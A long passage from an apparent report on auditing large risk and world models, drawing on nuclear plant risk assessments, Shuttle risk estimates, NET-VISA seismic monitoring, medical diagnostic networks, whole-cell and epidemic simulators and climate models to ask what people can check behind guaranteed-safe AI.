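Even a small plant model produces more combinations of failures than anyone could read. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes a generic model of a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type. Its 249 basic events, 418 gates, 77 fault trees and 11 event trees produce more than two million cut sets, which are combinations of basic events that together lead to an accident. At five minutes per item, the rate assumed earlier for MUNIN, an auditor could check the basic events in about 21 hours, but the cut sets would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

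Models of real plants are larger. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020) reports that RiskSpectrum, a program licensed for use at more than 60% of the world's nuclear plants, can handle tens of thousands of basic events. Checking a model with 20,000 basic events at the same rate would take about 1,700 hours.

In the United States, reviewers check nuclear risk models against a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS). The standard sets requirements for each part of the work, including the choice of initiating events, the data and the treatment of human error, and reviewers record where a model falls short. A companion standard, ASME/ANS's *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024), covers what happens after core damage begins.

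A typical review brings about half a dozen outside specialists to the plant for a week. If six people each work 40 hours, they can check about 2,900 items at five minutes each. That is enough time to judge the methods and examine a sample of the contents, but not to audit all of a large model.

Choosing the sample well helps a great deal. Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) report in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* that a few hundred cut sets usually accounted for at least 95% of the estimated core-damage frequency for one reactor. A reviewer could read 300 in about 25 hours. A cut set also lists related failures side by side, so a reviewer who sees "pump A fails, pump B fails" has an obvious reason to ask whether the pumps could fail together.

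However, the software ranks cut sets by the model's own estimates. If the analyst assumed that the three pumps in the example were independent, their joint failure would appear to cause core damage only once in 10 million years. That cut set would rank so low that reviewers would probably never read it, and for large models the software discards cut sets below a cutoff. A missing shared cause would therefore be hardest to find when omitting it made the risk estimate most wrong.

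### One site in fifteen years

In 2011, the NRC's commissioners ordered the broadest assessment the agency had ever attempted, known as a Level 3 assessment. Level 1 estimates how often the core is damaged, Level 2 estimates how often radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and land outside the plant. These levels are unrelated to the levels of world model in guaranteed-safe AI. The NRC chose Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owner had volunteered the site.

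The assessment covers the plant's two reactors, the spent fuel pools, and the dry casks that store older fuel. It includes all modes of operation and all accidental hazards, whether they start inside or outside the plant, but excludes sabotage and terrorism. It describes the plant as it was in 2012, so it was already out of date when the results appeared.

NRC staff had released 21 draft reports by 2026, according to the agency's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026). The main text of one, on accidents that start inside a reactor running at power, is 384 pages long (*Level 3 PRA Project Volume 3 (Draft)*, 2022). The NRC published a draft summary in May 2026 and took comments until July 20. It regards the summary as completing the project, although no final version appears to have come out yet.

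The reviewers included the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety, a group of reactor owners and an internal technical panel. Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, list what changed in the model of accidents inside one reactor, which has 36 initiating events. After internal reviews, the advisory committee's comments and a peer review against the ASME/ANS standard, the team:

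- changed the structure of most of the event trees;
- added the possibility that relief valves open and then fail to close, for every initiating event where this could happen;
- added ways in which cooling-water pumps and cooling-tower fans could fail from a common cause;
- re-examined human errors with an estimated probability of one in 10,000 or less, which it judged too low;
- repeated its analysis of how one human error makes another more likely.

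Most of these changes dealt with omissions and dependencies, errors that spreadsheet reviewers tend to miss. The nuclear reviewers probably did better because they had a detailed standard to compare the model with, and because the team had started from two existing models of the same plant, one from its owner and one from the NRC. Some common-cause failures appeared in the owner's model but not in the NRC's, so the team kept them. A hazard missing from both models and the standard would have been much harder to notice.

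The models still had errors and simplifications after review. Hunter and colleagues include an appendix listing possible improvements and errors they found late, which they leave for future work. Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, warn that limits on time, resources and plant information forced them to simplify some technical matters or not address them fully.

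The project also shows how much common causes matter at a real site. Cooper and Kuritzky estimate that one reactor would suffer core damage once in 8,000 years of operation, a frequency of 1.25 in 10,000 per year. If accidents at the two reactors were independent, both would suffer core damage in the same year about once in 64 million years. They estimate once in 77,000 years, about 800 times as often. Earthquakes account for 53% of that frequency and the loss of cooling water for 25%.

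The team largely assumed the strength of the links between the reactors, because failures that affect equipment at both are so rare that there are few data. It gave most common-cause failures at one reactor a 20% chance of also affecting the other, and used 100% for certain large groups of components and for many earthquake failures. This resembles the conservative modelling that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, but only the 100% figure is a true upper limit. The 20% figure is a judgement that the team considers cautious.

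### The risk from what nobody modelled

Nuclear analysts use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about what a model leaves out. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to prove that a set of event trees and fault trees is complete. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that whatever is missing adds little risk, and treated an omission as significant if it would at least double the total risk.

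They could not agree on whether WASH-1400 met that test. Nobody had found a new accident sequence of that importance in the three years since its publication, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few signs of one. Some members therefore thought that unknown sequences would add little to the risk, or at most multiply it by a small factor. Others had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

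Common causes make this harder to settle by experience. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, plant staff will see many single failures and some double ones before all three coincide. They can learn from these earlier failures. A single cause that disables all three systems may give no such warning. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the best protection is to defend against the events that could cause such failures, most of which people can list. Their list included fires, earthquakes, human error, floods and tsunamis.

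Regulators also allow for gaps in the model when they make decisions. Analysts estimate an upper limit on the risk from a known hazard that they have not modelled in detail, or show that the risk is too small to matter. For unknown hazards, the NRC requires safety margins and several independent barriers between the fuel and the public, whatever the model's result. It calls this approach "risk-informed" because the estimated risk is only one of the grounds for a decision.

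Critics have pointed to omissions that analysts knew about. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), in a critique written some years before its upload, objected that plant models assumed that ageing did no damage, that reactor vessels could not fail, and that workers made fewer mistakes than experience showed. The Vogtle assessment does include reactor vessel rupture as an initiating event, and it covers spent fuel, which earlier NRC assessments did not. So the scope of these models has widened slowly, over decades.

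Widening it further may be hard to justify commercially. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, praised the Vogtle project but opposed requiring such assessments for existing plants. Writing for the institute, Anderson (2026) said in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report* that regulators should first show that the safety benefits justify the complexity and cost.

### Predicted and observed accidents

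Plant models typically put the frequency of core damage between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), and lower for some new or upgraded plants. The world's power reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The best-known accidents with severe core damage are Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami cut their power. How well this record agrees with the predictions depends on what one counts.

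| What one counts | Number | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every reactor with a badly damaged core | 5 | one in 4,000 reactor-years |
| Every accident, with Fukushima as one | 3 | one in 6,700 reactor-years |
| Accidents at light-water reactors only, over about 16,000 reactor-years | 2 | one in 8,000 reactor-years |

Excluding Chernobyl makes sense if the aim is to test models of light-water reactors, which most countries use, because its design was very different. Some counts instead add partial meltdowns in early or experimental reactors. The predictions also concern individual plants, many of them modern or improved, whereas the historical rate averages over all plants, including old ones that nobody had modelled well.

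The record fits the upper end of the predicted range much better than the lower end. At a rate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the world should have had about two accidents so far, and the chance of three or more is 32%. At one per 100,000, that chance is about 0.11%. These calculations are for the average reactor, so they cannot show that any particular plant's estimate is wrong.

Whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three is partly a question about common causes. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* notes that traditional models consider one reactor at a time. Such models could not have estimated how often a tsunami would disable several reactors at a site. But the Lewis committee had included tsunamis on its list 33 years earlier, so Fukushima was a failure to take a known hazard seriously enough.

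### The Space Shuttle

NASA did a different kind of check on its Space Shuttle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how analysts used the programme's latest risk model and lessons from 30 years of flights to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. NASA's own safety office produced the study, and no item-by-item audit of the Shuttle model appears to have been published.

According to a news report on collectSPACE, managers originally put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. A retrospective NASA study put the risk at one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the Challenger disaster in 1986. Orr (2015), who analysed the Shuttle's flight software, cites the same study for a risk of one in 12 on the first flight. The lower figure may reflect the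 ejection seats on that flight.

The retrospective figures imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. They put the chance of one loss or none at about 25%, so they are consistent with what happened, though they may be somewhat too high. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of any loss in those flights would have been one in 4,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

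The managers' figure didn't come from a reviewed model, so it isn't evidence against such models. The engineers' estimate is more instructive because they knew the vehicle well and, if the later model is right, still underestimated the risk of the early flights by about a factor of ten. The later analysts had two disasters and decades of flight data to learn from, which showed them hazards that had been there from the start. Developers of a new kind of AI system would have no such record when they first needed a guarantee.

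### Ranking weaknesses and guaranteeing safety

Many practitioners would reply that such comparisons miss the main purpose of a risk assessment, which is to find a plant's weak points and decide what to fix first. Lewis and colleagues similarly recommended using the method to direct research and inspections, but advised against using it to determine absolute probabilities unless there were adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty.

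Ranking is easier than estimating absolute probabilities, as it was for the diagnostic networks. If an analyst underestimates every risk tenfold, the ranking doesn't change, so the plant's owner still fixes the right things first.

But omissions and missed dependencies can also distort a ranking, because they do not affect all risks equally. The WASH-1400 team concluded that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk of a meltdown, and Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced. At Vogtle, earthquakes are now the largest contributor to the estimated risk of losing both reactors. That is a different measure at a different plant, but it suggests how much the dependencies analysts include can affect a ranking.

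The Vogtle figures also show how hard it is to use these models to judge whether a plant meets an absolute limit. The estimate for the plant as it was in 2012 is slightly above one in 10,000 per year, a common benchmark for core damage. Anderson credits newer emergency equipment and procedures with roughly halving core-damage frequency, which would bring it below the benchmark. If the estimates were uncertain by even a factor of five, a range the Lewis committee thought too small for WASH-1400, the true frequency could be above or below the benchmark in both cases.

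Two professional models of this site differ substantially. Southern Nuclear's *10 CFR 50.54(f) NTTF 2.1 Seismic PRA Submittal* (2017), by the company that runs Vogtle, puts the frequency of core damage from earthquakes at 2.8 per million years. Cooper and Kuritzky's table implies that earthquakes damage both reactors at once about 6.9 times per million years. Damage to a given reactor must be at least as frequent as damage to both, so the NRC's estimate for one reactor is at least about two and a half times the company's. Part of the gap may come from different data on earthquakes or on the plant, or from the NRC team's cautious assumptions. A gap of that size might not matter for ranking, but a guarantee would require somebody to decide which model to believe.

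The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis committee, had doubted from the start that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk of a meltdown was well below the upper limit already known from operating experience. Even 20,000 reactor-years without an accident would establish, with 95% confidence, only that the average rate was below about one in 6,700 per reactor-year. A claim of one in a million would therefore have to rest almost entirely on the model.

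## Hybrid models and large simulators

Nuclear analysts and the builders of diagnostic networks had more to model than people had time for. A hybrid model takes less of people's time because they write most of the structure and software fits the numbers to data. A simulator uses rules and published measurements to calculate what happens step by step.

Both methods have widened the scope of models. Four well-documented examples cover earthquakes and explosions anywhere on Earth, hundreds of diseases, nearly all the molecules in a bacterium, and a national epidemic. But a model stays easy to check only if a few general rules describe its whole subject, and only the earthquake model clearly meets that condition.

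### NET-VISA

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The organisation preparing to enforce it runs a worldwide sensor network, including about 120 seismic stations, and a data centre in Vienna. The stations report many thousands of signals a day, and as many as 90% of them are false. The centre must work out which signals came from the same earthquake or explosion, and when and where each event happened. Its older program, Global Association, groups signals using hand-tuned rules. It missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant size range, and about half of the events it reported were not real, so a large team of analysts corrected its lists.

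Arora, Russell and Sudderth, in *NET-VISA*, describe the Bayesian system that they began building in 2009 as an alternative. It is a generative model, meaning that it describes how the data come about, from the first cause to the final reading:

- Earthquakes and explosions happen independently, at an average of 4.6 an hour worldwide.
- Each event has a location, a depth and a magnitude. Most happen near past events, and each step up in magnitude makes them ten times rarer.
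- An event sends out 14 kinds of seismic wave. The chance that a station detects a given wave depends on the event's magnitude, its depth and its distance from the station.
- A detected wave arrives at the time that a standard model of the Earth predicts, plus or minus a random error. The signal's direction, angle and strength also have random errors.
- Stations also report false signals, some from noise and some from the fading tail of an earlier signal.

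The program then works backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | signals) ∝ P(events) × P(signals | events)

It searches for the set of events that makes this product largest. It also counts a station's failure to detect anything as evidence, which the older methods typically ignored. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a supposed explosion and recorded nothing, the odds that the explosion happened fall by a factor of about ten.

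Arora and colleagues tested the system on a week of data they had not used for fitting. They compared both programs' output with the analysts' corrected list of 832 events.

| Magnitude | Events | Found by Global Association | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

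NET-VISA missed about 96 events, roughly 60% fewer than the older program's 252 or so, with no increase in false events. The true improvement may be larger, because the analysts had missed some real events. A national earthquake list based on many more stations had 132 events in the continental United States that week. The analysts' list included 3% of them, and NET-VISA found 14%.

The data centre then ran its own evaluation and got broadly similar results. The evaluation included the aftershocks of the March 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, a hard case because aftershocks violate the assumption that events happen independently. NET-VISA still matched 15% more of the confirmed events than the older program, although it needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up.

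### Why a model of the whole Earth could be so compact

Arora and colleagues describe the entire model in about eight journal pages, including graphs, but it has many fitted numbers. Each of the 120 stations has 27 for each of the 14 kinds of wave, mostly for predicting whether the station will detect the wave and how strong the signal will be. That makes about 45,000, almost the same number as in QMR-DT, the diagnostic network derived from INTERNIST-1.

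But the two models are very different to audit. In QMR-DT, checking the link between one disease and one symptom doesn't help to check the next link, so someone would have to judge each of them. In NET-VISA, the same few formulas apply at every station, and software fits the numbers to a few months of records. An auditor can check the formulas and the fitting procedure, and then look for stations with odd results. Where a station has few records, the procedure pulls its numbers towards the average for all stations, which limits the errors that sparse data can cause.

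The formulas can be this general because seismic waves obey the same physics everywhere. The standard travel-time model requires only an event's depth and its distance from the station. It ignores local differences in the Earth's crust, but the random error term covers their effect on arrival times. Software can estimate the usual size of these errors from the network's extensive data on ordinary earthquakes.

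NET-VISA also addresses a narrow question. It estimates the time, location, depth and magnitude of seismic events, but not whether an event was a nuclear test, who carried out the test or how other governments will respond. Its scope is global only in geography. A model of what an AI system might do to the world could not rely, as NET-VISA does, on one set of physical laws.

Written assumptions also made some weaknesses easier to explain. The 2013 version treats all depths down to 700 kilometres as equally likely, although deep earthquakes cluster in known areas. NET-VISA did slightly worse than the older program on events between 400 and 600 kilometres deep, though the test had only 27 of them. Arora and colleagues could point to the depth assumption as a disadvantage here. They also assumed that timing errors for different waves at one station are independent. When they checked the data,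 they found some correlation, but too little to seriously harm performance.

For a test ban, the most important assumption is where events can happen. A state might test a weapon where no earthquake has occurred, and a model fitted only to past events would give that place almost no probability. Arora and colleagues therefore spread 0.1% of the probability evenly over the whole globe. This avoids a mistake like Nathwani's in Pathfinder, where a probability of zero made a rare finding impossible to accept. The 0.1% is enough because clear signals are such strong evidence. In one of the paper's worked examples, signals at two stations in Australia each multiplied the odds of a real event by more than 400,000.

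### NET-VISA in use

NET-VISA has still not replaced the older program, Global Association. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues explain in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that analysts first review Global Association's list and then use NET-VISA to look for events missing from it. The data centre has worked this way since January 2018. They compared periods before and after the change and attribute to it a 4.6% increase in the number of events on the analysts' list, or about seven more a day. They recommend swapping the two programs so that analysts start from NET-VISA's list.

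Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2023), who reviewed the system for Geoscience Australia, agreed that it does better than Global Association. But some of the events it forms break the centre's rules on what counts as an event, and applying those rules lowers its performance by 5%. The rules date from an earlier experiment and are partly meant to limit the analysts' workload, so Nikolova and Spiliopoulos suggest revising them.

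NET-VISA relearns its numbers every week, and a person spending five minutes on each would need nearly two years to check one week's set. Experts also worried that an error during training could disrupt operations, according to *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, a September 2025 poster by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues. The team tried fitting the numbers once, to about ten years of data, instead. In a test on about eight weeks of events, the system found 78.0% of the analysts' events, up from 77.0%. A fixed set of numbers would also stay the same long enough for an auditor to examine it.

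No one appears to have checked the fitted numbers one by one. Analysts instead check the events the system proposes and search for events it missed. Ali, Alamneh and Rambolamanana (2025), in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, found that this search still adds significantly to the final lists. This process works because analysts can look at the original recordings a few hours later and correct mistakes. A verifier that approves an AI system's action in advance would not have this later opportunity to correct a mistake.

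SIGVISA, a research successor to NET-VISA, models the recorded ground motion itself. NET-VISA instead receives a list of detected signals from other software, so it cannot recover a wave that this software missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that SIGVISA found many more small events than existing systems at the same rate of false events, and reduced the average location error by a factor of four. Although SIGVISA models more of the process than NET-VISA, it remains interpretable because its variables still have physical meanings, such as a wave's arrival time and amplitude.

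### Babylon's diagnostic model

Medicine has no equivalent of the travel-time formula. Babylon Health, a London company that offered medical advice through an app, built its diagnostic model much like QMR-DT but added a layer of risk factors, such as smoking, that affect the probability of diseases. Diseases then cause symptoms under the noisy-OR rule. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) report in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* that the model relates hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms. The base rates came from epidemiological data, and the probabilities on the links from doctors and several medical sources.

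Richens and colleagues left this model unchanged but used it to answer a different question. A diagnostic network normally ranks diseases by how probable they are given the patient's symptoms and risk factors. A disease can therefore rank highly merely because it is common among similar patients. In the paper's example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients but probably isn't causing these symptoms, whereas angina may well be.

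Their alternative is counterfactual, meaning it concerns what would have happened under different conditions. One version, expected sufficiency, is the number of the patient's symptoms expected to remain if every other possible cause were switched off.

A simplified example with invented figures has one symptom, chest pain. A smoker has a 30% chance of emphysema, which causes chest pain in 2% of cases, and a 3% chance of angina, which causes it in 60%. Other causes produce chest pain in 5% of smokers. By the noisy-OR rule, the probability of chest pain is

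1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.02) × (1 − 0.03 × 0.60) ≈ 0.073

| Disease | Probability that a smoker with chest pain has it | Expected sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 35% | 0.30 × 0.02 / 0.073 ≈ 0.08 |
| Angina | 26% | 0.03 × 0.60 / 0.073 ≈ 0.25 |

The usual ranking puts emphysema first and the counterfactual ranking puts angina first, with exactly the same numbers in the network.

Richens and colleagues tested both rankings on 1,671 written cases. One doctor wrote each case, and several others checked that it was realistic. Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 cases and could list as many diseases as they liked. For each case, the program then gave a list as long as the doctor's, and an answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list.

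| Who or what diagnosed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| The model, ranking by probability | 72.5% |
| The model, ranking by counterfactual | 77.3% |

With the counterfactual ranking, the model did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors. This ranking improved on the usual one most for rare diseases. It placed the true disease higher in 29% of the cases with rare diseases and 33% of those with very rare ones.

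The gap between the last two rows is the most interesting result for an auditor. Two experts could agree on every variable, link and number in a network and still get different answers from it, one clearly better than the other. An audit therefore has to cover both the model and the question put to it. In guaranteed-safe AI, the safety specification largely determines that question.

The test shows less about scope, because every true disease had a place in the model's ranking and so was evidently in the model. INTERNIST-1 had lacked a diagnosis for many difficult real cases, and Babylon's test does not measure how often its model would lack one. However, the doctors received extra case notes that the model could not use, which should have given the doctors an advantage.

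### What outsiders could check

Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) quotes Johri, then Babylon's chief scientist, as saying that the company's clinicians and engineers could look inside the symptom checker and follow its reasoning. People outside the company mostly had to judge it by its answers.

The findings were mixed at best. Hamish Fraser, a health informatics researcher, helped test several symptom checkers for *Wired UK* in 2017, and Babylon's was the worst at identifying common illnesses. The next year, Babylon announced that its software could diagnose common diseases as well as doctors, based on its own study comparing the software with seven doctors. Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) examined that study in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. Undark reports that they found no convincing evidence that the software would outperform doctors in any realistic situation,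 and thought it might do significantly worse. Babylon replied that it stood by the results, but that the study was preliminary and its paper had called for larger studies with real patients. The 2020 test was much larger, but it still used written cases instead of real patients.

In 2019, an anonymous hospital consultant entered sudden chest pain and nausea into the symptom checker twice, once as a 59-year-old female smoker and once as a male smoker of the same age. For the woman, it suggested depression or a panic attack. For the man, it also suggested serious heart problems and advised going to an emergency department or calling an ambulance. Outsiders could not tell whether the difference came from a wrong number, a missing link or the rule for choosing which diseases to display. The base rates might have been right, since heart disease is less common in women of that age, but the advice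 would still have been dangerous.

The 2020 paper didn't make much more of the model public. In a *Publisher Correction* (2020), Richens and colleagues reported that the paper's data file had been changed after publication to remove sensitive intellectual property. Their *Author Correction* (2021) replaced a statement that they had no competing interests with one saying that all three worked for Babylon. They also announced that the code and anonymised results were public, but that researchers would need the company's approval and a non-disclosure agreement to see the full cases.

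The public code does not include the medical model. According to its documentation, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, the supplied networks are random, and the option for reproducing the paper uses precomputed results. An outsider could therefore confirm the reported scores but could not inspect any of the medical probabilities. Also according to the documentation, the company's product never used the study's model, so even full access to that model would not have explained the chest-pain case.

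A newer system avoids this secrecy. In *Clinical Diagnosis of Rare Diseases using Leaky Noisy-OR Bayesian Networks*, Roucoux and Jodogne used public databases from 2025 to build a network of 8,363 rare diseases, 9,204 findings and 156,168 links, and they released the code. The network has nearly 16 times as many diseases as QMR-DT, and a program assembled it in about six seconds.

Roucoux and Jodogne argue that such a network supports expert validation and regulatory audits because every link has a clear meaning. Each link is readable, but checking the links and base rates at five minutes each would take one person about seven years, and the paper doesn't describe such a review. Experts curate the underlying databases, but that safeguard doesn't cover assumptions added in the conversion. For instance, the probability that something outside the model causes a finding comes from a formula based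 on how many diseases can cause that finding. The network also assumes, as QMR-DT did three decades earlier, that no disease makes another more likely.

The network included the correct disease in its first three suggestions for 56% of 384 published cases of real patients, similar to the results reported for leading systems. In 66 cases (17%), the correct disease was not among its first hundred suggestions. CADUCEUS, the planned successor to INTERNIST-1, failed because it required too much labour. Automatic construction solved that problem for building the network, but not for auditing it.

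### One bacterium

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of medical diagnosis requires a model of the human body. The closest biologists have come to a complete model of any living thing is the whole-cell model, which simulates a cell's molecules over the cell's life.

The first model covered *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that infects the human urinary and genital tracts. According to *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, the builders chose it mainly because it has one of the smallest known genomes, with fewer genes of unknown function than other organisms. Even so, the model contains 1,900 parameters taken from more than 900 publications, and its program runs to nearly 3,000 pages.

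The builders divided the cell into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and modeled each with whatever kind of mathematics suited it. The processes run separately for one simulated second, update a shared description of the cell, and then repeat. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* lists 16 groups of variables in this description, including the number of copies of each protein and the positions of molecules on the DNA. A specialist can therefore read one process at a time, as Mahoney and Laskey intended with their modules. But a mistake in one process changes the shared description, which affects the other processes one simulated second later.

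One person could check the 1,900 parameters in four weeks, at five minutes each. Formally inspecting the program would take around seven person-years at Fagan's rates, assuming 50 lines per page and therefore about 150,000 lines. There appears to be no record of anyone doing this. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a critical review, notes that the original publication did not fully specify some of the equations, so a reader would have to find them in the code.

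Sensitivity analysis is slow as well, because simulating one cell takes about a day on one processor core. Raising and lowering each parameter once would take more than ten years on one core, or about a month on 128 cores. Chance events also make each simulated cell different, so a proper analysis would have to repeat every run many times.

*Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that 128 simulated cells agreed with experiments on the bacterium's division rate, chemical composition and gene activity. This is impressive for a model assembled from hundreds of separate studies. But agreement on such broad measures is only weak evidence that any one of the model's 1,900 parameters is correct, because errors in several parameters can cancel out.

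A later model, of *E. coli*, showed that simulation can also help check data. Its builders combined large sets of measurements from different sources, and running the model showed where the measurements conflicted with each other or with how the cell behaves.

An invented example shows how this can happen. One laboratory counts an average of 10,000 ribosomes in each cell. A second finds that each ribosome adds 15 amino acids a second to the protein it is assembling. A third finds that a cell must make protein containing 600 million amino acids before it divides, and everyone agrees that it divides every 40 minutes. Each figure looks reasonable, but 10,000 × 15 × 2,400 seconds gives only 360 million amino acids. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or something is missing from the model.

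An auditor who compared each number with its source would approve all of them. Simulation is a useful addition to human review because it can catch contradictions between numbers that no one would think to compare. It can't catch errors that are consistent with the other numbers, and it doesn't show which of the conflicting numbers to correct.

*Mycoplasma genitalium* is a single cell with about 480 proteins. Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes and tens of trillions of cells of many types that exchange signals. A diagnostic model can work without molecular detail, as INTERNIST-1 did. But some questions, such as whether a new compound will harm people, have no clinical record to draw on. Answering them from a model of how the body works would require much of the kind of detail that had to be gathered from 900 publications for one of the simplest organisms known.

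### CovidSim

In an epidemic, the missing detail is mostly about people. A team at Imperial College London used the simulator CovidSim for *Report 9*, which it published on 16 March 2020. The report estimated how measures such as social distancing would affect deaths and demand for hospital care, and it influenced the UK government's response. The team did not release the simulator's code immediately.

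Once a rewritten version was public, Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge ran it for CODECHECK, a scheme in which volunteers test whether published code produces the published results. CODECHECK (2020) issued the certificate on 29 May. The University of Cambridge reported that he had reproduced the report's main finding on the effect of such measures but had not reviewed the epidemiology, which the scheme does not ask checkers to do. 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch archive that offers these checks, warns that they do not assess scientific correctness or the quality of the code. Eglen's check showed that someone else could obtain the published figures, but it did not test the assumptions behind them.

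A second group studied how far the results depended on the model's inputs. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*, found that 19 of its 940 parameters had the most influence. By the account in Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), only three of them produced half of the variation in the results:

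- how long an infected person takes to become infectious;
- how long such a person waits before isolating;
- how well social distancing works.

An earlier announcement by the University of Amsterdam (2020) put their share at up to two-thirds.

At five minutes per parameter, an auditor would need about 78 hours to check all 940 but only about an hour and a half to check the 19. However, five minutes is far too short for the three that matter most. Only the first is a biological quantity that researchers can measure in patients. The other two depend on how people behave and what the government tells them to do, and in March 2020 nobody had data on how the British public would respond to a lockdown.

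Edeling and colleagues also found that CovidSim magnified uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300%. Small errors grow in an epidemic model because each round of infection multiplies the one before. If every infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round. If the true figure is 1.65, only 10% higher, there are about 150. Henrion and colleagues had warned that networks used for prediction might be more sensitive to wrong numbers than diagnostic ones, and CovidSim is a predictive model that is clearly sensitive to them.

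More seriously, uncertain parameters could not account for all of the error. Edeling and colleagues compared the model with what had happened and found substantial bias and a poor fit. They concluded that researchers also have to examine the model's structure and the scenarios it assumes. As with the diagnostic networks, sensitivity analysis could not show what the program left out.

CovidSim can still be used, according to the University of Amsterdam's announcement, which adds that Peter Coveney, who led the research, was reluctant to criticise its predictions. A rough comparison may be enough for a government choosing between a lockdown and no action. But CovidSim's record does not suggest that checking its code and its most influential parameters would have been enough to guarantee a numerical limit on deaths.

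### Errors in climate models

Edeling and colleagues could at least trace much of the variation to a few inputs. In climate models, it can be hard even to identify which part of the program is at fault. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argue that this difficulty is inherent in how scientists develop such models. A climate model has separate modules for the atmosphere, oceans, ice and other parts of the climate, but they exchange results constantly while it runs. Modellers also adjust uncertain parameters until the whole model behaves realistically, so each module comes to depend on the others' faults.

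Suppose one module makes clouds reflect 5 watts per square metre too little sunlight, while another makes snow and ice reflect 5 watts too much. The total is right, and the simulated temperatures match the record. If a team corrects the clouds, the match gets worse, and the team might reasonably conclude that the correction was a mistake. An expert who audits a single module can face the same problem, because correcting that module may make the whole model less accurate.

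Modellers have partial answers to this. They can run the atmosphere module alone over measured sea temperatures, which removes errors from the ocean module. They can also start the model from the observed weather and see which errors appear within days, before the slower parts of the system respond. Comparing models from different institutions helps too, although these models often share methods and code. These tests are good at finding faults that lie within a single module or show up quickly, but they are much less helpful for errors that emerge only as oceans, ice and atmosphere affect one another over decades, the timescale on which a geoengineering scheme would have to be safe.

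## What machine checking and AI authorship leave for people to check

Much of the difficulty so far has come from a shortage of human labour. Myers gave up on CADUCEUS because it needed a century of work, and a typical team of nuclear reviewers spends only a week at a plant. But by late 2026, AI systems could write large formal models and prove theorems about them, and small programs could check the proofs. If people need to read only what the AI proved and what the proof assumes, the labour shortage may no longer limit them.

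This argument is largely right about proofs. It is weaker for world models, because the world model is itself one of the proof's assumptions.

### Certificates and small checkers

A certificate is evidence that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, the factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can check them by multiplying, and it doesn't matter whether they came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess.

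A safety certificate works the same way. Suppose water collects in a pit in the cellar floor. At the start of each hour, a controller switches the pump on if the water is at least 10 cm deep, and otherwise leaves it off. At most 4 cm of water flows in per hour, and the pump removes 6 cm. The specification requires the water to stay below 20 cm. Simulating thousands of hours could never cover every possible future, but one short claim can: at the start of every hour, the water is below 14 cm. A checker needs four steps:

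- The pit starts empty, so the claim holds in the first hour.
- If the water is below 10 cm, the pump stays off, and an hour later the water is below 10 + 4 = 14 cm.
- If the water is between 10 and 14 cm, the pump runs, and an hour later the water is below 14 + 4 − 6 = 12 cm.
- Even if an hour's inflow arrives all at once, the water stays below 14 + 4 = 18 cm, which is within the limit.

If the claim had been 12 cm instead of 14, the second step would have failed and the checker would have rejected it. Ammann wants AI to find certificates for systems far too complicated for people to analyse, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. Finding these certificates would be hard, but the checker would stay small enough to trust.

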